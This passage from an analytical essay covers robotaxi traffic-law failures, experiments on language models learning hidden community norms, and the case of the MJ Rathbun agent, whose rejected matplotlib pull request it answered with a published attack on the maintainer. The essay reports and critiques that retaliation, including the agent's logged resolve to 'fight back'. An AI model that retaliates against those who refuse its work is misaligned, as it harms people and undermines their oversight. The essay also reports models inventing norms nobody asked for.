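To get that authorisation, an operator must certify in writing that its vehicles are "capable of operating in compliance with applicable traffic and motor vehicle laws" and supply a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. Neither requirement is a driving test, and a vehicle that is capable of obeying the law may not always do so.

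Once the cars are on the road, two groups inside Waymo make most of the safety decisions. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the cause of a fault, and its Safety Board then decided on the recall. NHTSA can investigate and press for a wider recall, but it may hear of a problem late. For example, its inquiry into how Waymo's cars drive around school buses began with a media report.

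### What went wrong as the service grew

Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo's September announcement lists the 14 cities open to the public, and the fifteenth is presumably Las Vegas.

Many of the failures involved unusual situations. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the delay made no significant difference. Cities also have to learn how to deal with the cars. Austin had trained its emergency crews for such incidents, but Dallas, where Waymo had opened to the public the week before, was still working out its procedures.

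*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found other disrupted emergency responses, as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Federal investigators are also reviewing cases in Austin in which cars drove past lowered railway barriers and the wrong way on a university campus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Because of another fault, cars could slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads.

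Roadworks on freeways have caused Waymo the most persistent trouble. In its June 2026 recall, Waymo said the software had failed to recognise a construction zone or had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that at least eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled more than 4,400 of them. It also suspended freeway trips throughout the United States, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

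### School buses in Austin

Passing a school bus that has its stop arm out is illegal in all 50 states, so Waymo's cars had no new rule to learn in Austin. But cameras on the city's school buses recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The local school district, Austin ISD, wrote to Waymo that one car had driven on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

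NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The software was supposed to keep a car stopped for a school bus, but also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include buses. These two instructions had not caused this problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were obstructing it, and drove past to get out of its way.

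The software contained the rule, and the cars often began to follow it by slowing or stopping, but they broke it because another rule took precedence. The software lacked the correct ranking of the two rules, which most human drivers would find too obvious to need stating. This failure differs from ignorance, carried-over habit and a choice to disobey, and giving the cars a copy of the Texas traffic code would not have fixed it.

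| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software, which most cars have by mid-September |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later traces to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a car passes a school bus in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving during bus hours |
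| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for the fault it has already fixed |
| 12 January 2026 | The district records its 24th violation |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

In its letter of 20 November, the district complained of five violations since Waymo had reported that the update was in place. These five are weak evidence that the update failed. The last of the 19 violations on video happened three days before the update reached every car, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

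Later violations are harder to excuse. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three more violations followed. Waymo used the test to collect data on different bus-light patterns, which suggests that its cars also had trouble recognising the signals. The original fault may not have caused all the violations, since Waymo linked only 12 citations to it.

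On 12 January, a remote assistant's error led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes how the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and then sent the assistant a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly stopped the car and identified what to check, but the supervisor's wrong answer overruled it. Supervision makes a newcomer safer only if the supervisor sees the situation at least as well as the newcomer does.

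### Whether the fix worked

Austin recorded 19 violations in the first 12 or 13 weeks of the school year, or about three every two weeks. From then until the end of March it recorded about seven, or roughly one every two weeks of term. The fix probably prevented many violations but not all of them, though the number of Waymo cars in the city may also have changed.

NHTSA's finding looks less favourable. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. However, the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and NHTSA's new inquiry. A larger fleet in more cities would also meet more buses. The count could therefore rise even if each car became much less likely to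 pass a bus illegally. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The school district argued that human drivers learn faster than Waymo's cars. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). He later told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning".

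This comparison is partly unfair because the district mails each ticket to the vehicle's registered owner. Most people are responsible for one car that may seldom meet a school bus, while Waymo is responsible for all its robotaxis in the city. But the cars all run the same software, so a second car that makes the same mistake is more like a repeat offender than a second driver, and in that respect the comparison is fair.

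Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated software handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, since only 24 of the more than 7,000 tickets the school district had issued for illegal passing went to Waymo. Confirming it would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and neither Waymo nor the district has given those numbers.

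The tickets probably did little to stop the offences. They cost $300 each, so 25 came to about $7,500. Waymo paid every one on time and the offences continued, as they did among New York's diplomats, who ignored their fines. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the company refused the one change the district asked for, to stop driving during bus hours.

### One correction for every car

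After finding a fault in how its cars handled standing water, Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days by updating their maps and tightening their weather limits. The changes had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). No campaign can change the behaviour of that many human drivers so quickly, and New Zealand has to brief each new group of visitors. If one Waymo car drives into a flooded road in Texas, the company can change how its cars in Florida drive in the rain.

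Errors spread in the same way. One software release gave thousands of cars the same fault, which led them to drive past stopped school buses. Human drivers make many different mistakes, and one person's bad habit doesn't spread to other cars like this. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, it would have driven about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the repair, and the fault was present for most of those miles.

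Installing an update in stages should limit the damage from a fault, since a company can watch a few cars before it updates the rest. But a small trial may include too few encounters with school buses to reveal a fault, especially if it starts in the summer holidays. Waymo's first known incident came after the August release was already in wide use.

A correction can also be installed quickly and still be wrong. The freeway update of early November took effect quickly, but within days cars were driving in closed lanes again. Limiting where the cars drive is more reliable than correcting how they drive, because a car that stays off the freeway can't misread the cones there. Waymo can reverse graduated exposure for its whole fleet overnight, which no licensing authority could do with its drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could also have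 put safety drivers back in its cars in Austin.

### When local drivers break the law

So far the cars had broken rules Waymo wanted them to follow. It is harder to decide whether they should break a rule on purpose because local drivers do. Lu and colleagues see it as a shortcoming that self-driving cars haven't absorbed local driving culture, which sometimes conflicts with the law.

The main argument for adapting to local norms is that other road users act on what they expect a driver to do. If everyone on a road drives slightly above the limit, a car that keeps to the limit forces others to brake or overtake. If drivers in a town never stop at pedestrian crossings, a car that does may be hit from behind, or may encourage a pedestrian to step in front of traffic in the next lane. A human newcomer who followed the law exactly in such places might still cause a crash.

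Safety researchers and regulators begin with what the law requires. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to take its cars off the road once it has documented proof that they are breaking traffic rules. The question would be more pressing if the company had chosen to break them. A person who speeds can claim not to have noticed, but a company would have to write speeding into its software, which would then apply to thousands of cars. In Texas, the company would also have to reconcile that choice with its certification that the cars can comply with traffic law.

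Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, illegally passed the bus on 12 January, and the other five presumably had human drivers. Software that learned local customs by watching that street would have learned to pass school buses. But people in Austin don't accept this behaviour, since the district tickets it and parents are angry about it. Copying it would be over-imitation and would put children at risk.

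A robotaxi can use local customs to predict other drivers, and it can follow those customs wherever the law leaves a choice, such as how large a gap to accept when merging. In a smaller set of cases, obeying the rule is dangerous, such as when a car has to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. Regulators are better placed than companies to decide which exceptions to allow, because a company gains from faster trips while other road users bear much of the risk.

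Keeping to the law may also become easier as fleets grow. A single cautious car gets in other drivers' way, but local drivers may learn to expect such cars when there are many of them, as in San Francisco, which has more than 1,200. However, locals on Rhodes mostly reported that they did not adapt to tourists, so local drivers may not adapt to Waymo's cars either.

### Safety in the first months

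Waymo's overall safety figures are very good. In August 2026, after more than 350 million driverless kilometres, it reported 16 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had (about 94% fewer), 14 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and six times fewer that injured cyclists. By late September the distance driven had reached about 435 million kilometres (270 million miles), and Waymo estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries.

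These figures combine cities where Waymo has driven for years with ones it has just entered. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have about two thirds of the cars in Herger's table, so a poor start in Denver would barely affect the average. Waymo does not appear to publish figures by time since launch, which a comparison with newly arrived human drivers would require.

The closest evidence on whether Waymo's software learns a city comes from Los Angeles. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that crashes there had tripled as the fleet grew, but that the rate per mile had fallen and most crashes were minor. The lower rate could mean that the software had learned the city, but it could equally come from general improvements that reached every city at once, or from a change in where the cars drive.

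Comparing new and old cities in the same month, with the same software, would separate these explanations, but crashes are too rare to give a quick answer. At the fleet's average of about 1,000 miles per car per week, 50 cars in a new city would cover about 650,000 miles in three months. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about three injury crashes per million miles. Even if its cars began no safer than human drivers, the new city would see only about two more injury crashes over that distance than an established one, which could easily be chance. Hard braking and honks from other drivers are much more common, so they would reveal any trouble with local traffic sooner.

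## Language models as newcomers in experimental communities

When Waymo's cars received tickets in Austin, engineers had to find the fault and change the software because the cars did not learn from the tickets. An AI agent with normative competence could do some of this work itself, by using behaviour and sanctions to infer what a community requires. In two experiments published in autumn 2026, researchers tested language models for this ability by placing them in small artificial communities, each with an unstated norm.

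Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of both papers, has made the main case for building AI with this ability. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticised the idea of extracting people's preferences or values and embedding them directly in AI systems. Hadfield argued that societies run on shared judgments about behaviour. Because these judgments change, Hadfield said, a static document such as a constitution is not enough, and an AI system has to be able to adapt. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) add in *Reading the Room* that norms vary too much and change too fast for training data to keep up.

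A simpler solution is to tell the agent the norms, as developers do when they give working agents instruction files. Instructions can't cover norms that nobody has thought to write down, so the case for normative competence depends on how much those unwritten norms matter.

The ability to learn unstated conventions also does not guarantee good behaviour. The diplomats in New York learned that the city could not punish their parking violations, and committed more of them as a result. Wynn and colleagues warn that models skilled at adopting unstated conventions could make deception and manipulation easier in online groups.

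### Silly rules

Both experiments use norms with no obvious purpose, such as a ban on leaving a café by the left-hand door. The idea comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which distinguishes important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly" ones, such as dress codes. Other people benefit directly when someone follows an important rule but gain nothing material when someone follows a silly one, although the group may care about it a great deal.

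A rule can be arbitrary without being silly in this sense. Keeping left in New Zealand is arbitrary, since keeping right would work just as well, but a driver who breaks the rule can kill someone.

The paper's main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows. They use only dark feathers, and smoke every part, including the feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would leave out much of this. One exception is a man who uses bright feathers, and the others mock him, which is evidence that dark feathers are a norm and not just a habit.

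Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think groups keep such rules because they show whether people still enforce rules at all. They simulated groups of 100 members, who gain a point when a bystander enforces an important rule on their behalf and lose one when the bystander doesn't. If enforcing costs almost nothing, membership is worthwhile as long as more than half of the members are enforcers. Each member estimates that share as

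p = α / (α + β)

where α and β are the numbers of enforcers and non-enforcers the member has met, plus starting values that stand for earlier experience. A member with long experience might start at 30 and 20, an estimate of 60%. Meeting one non-enforcer lowers it only to 30/51, or 59%. A member who has lost confidence might start at 1.2 and 0.8, which is also 60%, but the same meeting lowers that estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%. Members like this may abandon a group that is worth staying in.

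Silly rules give members more evidence at little risk. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for every one whose response matters. After a loss of confidence, about 75% of groups with this many silly rules survived a long simulation, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When enforcers had actually become a minority, the groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members. The advantage disappears if silly rules are burdensome to uphold. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

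According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI newcomer that can't tell the two kinds of rule apart might expect speed limits to vary from place to place as freely as dress codes do. It might also treat every enforced rule as equally important, which works until it can't follow them all. Waymo's cars made a related error when they drove past stopped school buses to get out of the buses' way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that if many self-driving cars ignore silly rules, human drivers could find it harder to judge how stable the other rules are.

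Experimenters have a more practical reason to use silly rules. A model that queues politely in a test may have learned about queues in training, but it can only have learned an invented norm from the community. The drawback is that real newcomers can often guess a norm from its purpose, and silly rules remove that clue, so the same models would probably do better with norms that make sense.

### Fifty hidden norms

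*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in a simulated café. The café is a grid of cells with 6 to 10 agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts show their social group. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. At each step it can move one cell or wait.

The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for breaking the norm, so one breach cancels the points for both goals. It also loses 5 points for a collision and 0.1 for every step. Whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red cross that everyone can see appears on that agent for one step. Simple planning programs control the other agents. All but one know the norm, and the newcomer can watch that one being penalized.

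The newcomer spends 200 steps in this community. At each step it records its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The researchers then hold the last guess fixed and give the newcomer six tests, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. To achieve "joint success", the newcomer has to complete both goals without ever breaking the norm.

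The researchers wrote 50 norms in four families. These are the results in the café:

| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue zigzags away from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
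| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67.0% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 66 of its 150 café tests when it had to discover the norm through 200 steps of experience, and 136 when the researchers told it the norm in a single sentence. Most of its failures in the first case therefore came from not knowing the norm, rather than from being unable to follow it.

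Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Each model had only one learning period per norm, so its three café tests for that norm all depended on the same guess. A difference of 11 percentage points across 50 norms could be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0% and failed every procedure test, while four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The weaker models also got in the other agents' way, so those agents had to take longer routes. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best score today is probably higher.

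Most of what the models did learn carried over to new places. Opus 5 still scored 51.3% in settings it had not seen, perhaps because a written rule about doors or queues applies equally well in a library and a café.

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents, using a separate agent for each norm and a million steps of practice. The better of two designs reached only 12.7%. In the café, these agents nearly always finished their tasks when there were no penalties, but seldom did with penalties because they waited on about 55% of steps. In about a fifth of the tests, they did nothing but wait. This waiting is an extreme form of the caution that may protect newly arrived migrants on the road.

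For the human result of 88.0%, the researchers counted the best attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had only a 41% chance of success, at least one in four would still succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). The figure was meant to show that people can solve most of the tasks, and it does, but it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than Opus 5.

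### Learning from one's own penalties

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every guess by how closely it matched the true norm. Human raters agreed with its scores in about 70% of the cases they checked. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

The guesses improved most after a model's own penalties, less after other agents' penalties, and hardly at all after other agents behaved acceptably. A newcomer that learns only from its own penalties has to break each norm at least once. That does little harm in a simulated café, but a robotaxi that learned about school buses this way could endanger children.

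In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without receiving a penalty. It changed its belief only at step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

In this world every breach brings a penalty, so a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the belief. But suppose the model thought that the community missed most breaches and punished only 5% of them, independently of one another. If its belief were true, the probability of seeing 173 breaches go unpunished would be

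0.95¹⁷³ ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,000. If there were no such rule, this is exactly what the model should expect to see. Even if it had started out 99% sure, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of its rule, the evidence should have reduced those odds to about 0.014 to 1 (99 × 0.00014). The model should then have been about 1% sure.

The way the experiment presents the evidence may explain part of this failure. When the newcomer receives a penalty, the penalty appears in its text prompt and in its memory, a text record of the last ten steps that also keeps up to five older penalties. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the picture. The record lists where the other agents were at each step, but not whether they were breaking the norm. To use the 173 moves, the model would have had to track them in its own notes. Adding other agents' penalties to the text record would show how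 much the presentation matters.

The average results are also weaker evidence of a failure than they look. Most of a newcomer's own penalties come when its guess about the norm is wrong, which is when it has the most to correct. A single acceptable move by someone else seldom contradicts that guess, so even an ideal learner would barely change its mind after most such moves. The run with 173 moves is stronger evidence of a failure, because those moves directly contradicted the model's belief.

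Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own penalties. Nobody measured how much they actually learned from each.

### Practising parts of the task

Li and colleagues then tried to train the ability into a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They gave it four kinds of exercise, using 33 of the norms, and tested it in the café on the other 17:

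| Exercise | Score on the exercise, before | Score on the exercise, after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a move the norm allows | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

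The model became much better at every exercise, but this hardly helped it learn a new norm in the café. The best result was 7 of 51 tests (13.7%). After training, its guesses still barely changed when it was shown how other agents behaved or what penalties they received.

The version trained only to judge others got 80% of its judgments right but passed no tests in the café. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the versions that practised choosing moves or picking norms first learned to imitate successful runs, and the judging version did not. The model was also very small, so the same exercises might help a larger one more.

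### A community that stops replying

In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a newcomer joins a conversation with two established agents. All three answer difficult multiple-choice questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds. The established agents follow one of 48 norms, such as including a smiley, beginning with the invented word "gramblix" or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, they withhold their reasoning and reply "No response."

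This resembles how people usually enforce unwritten norms more than a red cross does, since people tend to withdraw from an offender rather than confront them. It is also much less informative, because the newcomer learns that something was wrong but not what.

The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small model that answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning, so it can benefit from following the norm. It goes through 50 questions with the same community, at first only watching and then taking part more and more often.

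In the simplest version, the newcomer has only a memory of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, and less than 30% of its answers were correct. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

| Version | What it works from | What its instructions reveal |
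|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The last ten discussions | Nothing about a norm |
| Direct Edit | Sample conversations | To match the patterns in them |
| Infer + Edit | Conversations that follow the norm | That a norm exists |
| Contrastive | The same, plus the newcomer's refused messages | That a norm exists and may involve wording or symbols |
| Theory of Mind | Both sides' messages, plus guesses about what each agent believes | That a norm exists and may involve wording or symbols |

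Newcomers with the modules followed the norm much more often than the newcomer with only a memory. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that a newcomer needs some component dedicated to norms.

But the newcomers being compared differed in the hints they were given as well as in their design. The newcomer with only a memory had no hint that a norm existed. Its instructions were to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others avoided discussion. It was in much the same position as the Californian at an unsigned red light in New York. Three of the modules were told to look for a hidden norm, and two of these were also given hints about where to look. The improvement may have come from these hints as much as from the design of the modules. A newcomer with a memory and the same hints would have been a better baseline.

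Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit did about as well on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models used in the modules, but followed the norm only 12% of the time on GPT-5 Nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. If a module writes down a rule first and gets it wrong, it will apply the wrong rule consistently.

The type of norm mattered too. The modules followed norms about inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase 61% of the time, but norms about using a word an exact number of times only 17%. Exact counts may be difficult even for a model that knows the rule. Li and colleagues also tested a model that knew the norm, so they could distinguish not knowing a norm from being unable to follow it. Wynn and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a model, so their low scores may reflect both problems.

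The instructions may also have held back the Contrastive module, which scored zero on many norms. Its instructions for rewriting messages required plain text "with no special characters", but about a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji.

### Copying habits along with the norm

To test whether language models over-imitate, Wynn and colleagues gave individual established agents habits unrelated to the norm. If the norm is to include a smiley, for example, one agent might also write everything in lower case and another use exclamation marks everywhere. No agent refuses to answer a newcomer for leaving these habits out.

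The modules copied these habits anyway, and those that followed the norm most often copied the most of them. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module found this norm, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The module also made up purposes for the symbols, with the lightning bolt marking paragraphs and the star marking secondary points in lists.

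A careful newcomer could have separated the norm from the habits. Both established agents always follow the norm, so a habit that only one of them has can't be the norm. The newcomer could also test four candidates by sending a message that includes only two of them. A proper reply would mean the norm is one of those two, and a refusal would mean it is one of the others. A second message would then identify the norm. None of the modules plans its messages this way, but the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which compare the newcomer's messages with those of the established agents, copied fewer habits than Infer + Edit.

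Many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm, but the counting method exaggerates this. The researchers counted a message as over-imitation if it contained any of the habits. If a community had three habits and a model copied each one independently 40% of the time, it would copy at least one 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A message can also contain a word like "side" by chance.

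Whether Direct Edit made a mistake is also debatable, because it was instructed to make the newcomer's message consistent with the patterns in the conversations, and the habits were among those patterns.

### When copying had a cost

Wynn and colleagues cite research finding that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer. Both the newcomer and the modules were told about the limit.

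Nearly every combination of module and model followed the norm less often and answered fewer questions correctly. Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, lost more than half its performance on both measures. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models had been imitating indiscriminately all along.

That is a reasonable reading, especially as the modules that had copied the most habits earlier had the largest drops. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers infer continued copying from the fall in performance. Long sonnets in the sample conversations could also have made it harder for a module to detect a single smiley, even if it had no tendency to write sonnets itself. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's messages would distinguish these explanations.

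### Why the two papers differ

Li and colleagues found much less copying. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or using the same exit. The model still passed every test for six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. The researchers conclude that simple imitation does not generally explain its success.

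One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the three models in the debate modules. It also had clearer evidence. A red cross shows who broke the norm and when, but a newcomer who gets "No response." has to work out which part of a long message broke the norm. Li and colleagues also chose norms that the model had already mastered, where a distraction should do the least harm.

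The two papers also use different measures. In the debate, copying a harmless habit counts as over-imitation even if the newcomer follows the norm perfectly. In the café, a newcomer that copied the pauses would lose only a tenth of a point for each one, and could still achieve joint success if it finished within 100 steps.

The models' written guesses suggest that the results are closer than the success rates imply. When Li and colleagues split each final guess into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were additions to the norm, and another 29% only repeated the model's instructions. In one case, the model correctly described an oddly shaped queue but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. In the test with irrelevant habits, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other agents' pauses as a sign of queueing and right of way, and missed that the bottom door was forbidden.

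Opus 5 therefore had the highest success rate while following many rules that did not exist. Following unnecessary rules does little harm in the café, where avoiding a corner adds a few steps. It would do more harm in a job, where an agent that treats every colleague's habit as compulsory may waste time or fail to do what its user wants. Running GPT-5.6 Sol or a newer model in the debate would show how much of the over-imitation came from using weaker models. Counting copied habits in the café, as well as passed tests, would show how much came from the scoring method.

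## Software agents in workplaces and open-source projects

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for people. The agent disputed this reason and published an article attacking him. It had been given the reason in a sentence, whereas newcomers in the experiments with hidden norms got a red cross or "No response." and had to guess what they had done wrong.

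### The task and the refusal

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a set of instructions, connections to services such as email, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule.

The agent first replaced one function with faster alternatives in 52 places across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost at once because the replacement could not combine arrays of different shapes. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent wrote that it should have tested the code before submitting it, and that it planned to look for more tasks labelled "good first issue". It was evidently able to correct its work when a test showed what had failed.

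Shambaugh then closed the pull request, the formal proposal to add the code, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he gives two reasons. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the work for volunteer reviewers. He had also written up this task for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The issue carried the "Good first issue" label (Willison, 2026).

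### Which norms were written down

| Norm | Where matplotlib stated it |
|---|---|
| People who use AI must understand their changes and be able to explain them | In its guide for contributors since at least version 3.10.1 |
| Bots and agents must not post AI-generated content | In its AI policy by 23 February 2026 |
| This particular task is for human beginners | In the discussion of the issue |
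| The project will close AI-generated pull requests on any good first issue | In a later version of the guide |
| Contributors must treat one another with respect | In its code of conduct |

The *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib 3.10.1 welcomed "any contributions" and described good first issues as particularly suited to new contributors, without saying that they had to be human. An agent that had read only that version could reasonably have thought it was eligible to contribute.

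The wording of the ban on agents comes from Golin (2026), who copied it into a proposal that another software project, NuttX, adopt the same policy. This was about two weeks after the agent's submission, so the wording may have changed. But Shambaugh said at the time that closing the pull request was in line with existing policy, and the agent's later apology also referred to a policy. The agent therefore probably broke an explicit norm that it had not read, as well as one that appeared only in the discussion of the task.

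Since then, the norm about beginners' tasks has become explicit. The newer edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* says the project will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues, because these issues are meant to bring in new contributors who may stay. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another Python project, bars AI from the project's easy tasks for a similar reason. NumPy's *AI Policy* does not allow agents to submit any pull requests on their own.

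Not everyone in open source accepts this norm. In the NuttX discussion, one developer called automated submission a natural next step and wanted the project to reject only low-value contributions, but Golin disagreed. An agent that has learned one project's norm could still be wrong about another's.

### How the agent responded

The agent's log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), describes what the agent called a "counterattack". It searched Shambaugh's history of contributions and found at least seven similar changes that the project had accepted. One of them made some code 25% faster, while the agent's change was expected to give a 36% improvement. The agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy in a blog post and linked to the post from the closed pull request. The lessons it recorded included that research is "weaponizable" and that it should "fight back".

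It also listed an appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers as a possible next step. Shambaugh replied on the pull request that asking for an explanation should have come first. He added that a personal attack would be inappropriate even without a written policy against it. Most people would find that norm too obvious to state.

The task existed to teach a beginner, and a faster solution from an agent did not serve that purpose. The agent argued that projects should judge code on its merits and ignore who wrote it. Many programmers would agree, which may be why the argument persuaded some readers. But the agent had applied a general expectation about open source where the local norm was different, much as tourists on Rhodes expected drivers to stop for them.

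In further discussion, the maintainers also found the code weak on its merits, because the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine. One reader of Shambaugh's post objected that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds. That might have avoided this dispute, but the agent would not have learned who the task was for, and it was already planning to look for similar tasks.

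The agent later apologised and drew lessons nearly opposite to those in its log. In a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, it wrote that maintainers set limits for good reasons, that it should have asked for clarification, and that it would do better at reading project policies.

### The operator's instructions

The person running the agent came forward anonymously that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and claimed not to have started the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me", as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

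An anonymous operator has an obvious motive to deny ordering the attack. Shambaugh believes the denial, but it remains unconfirmed.

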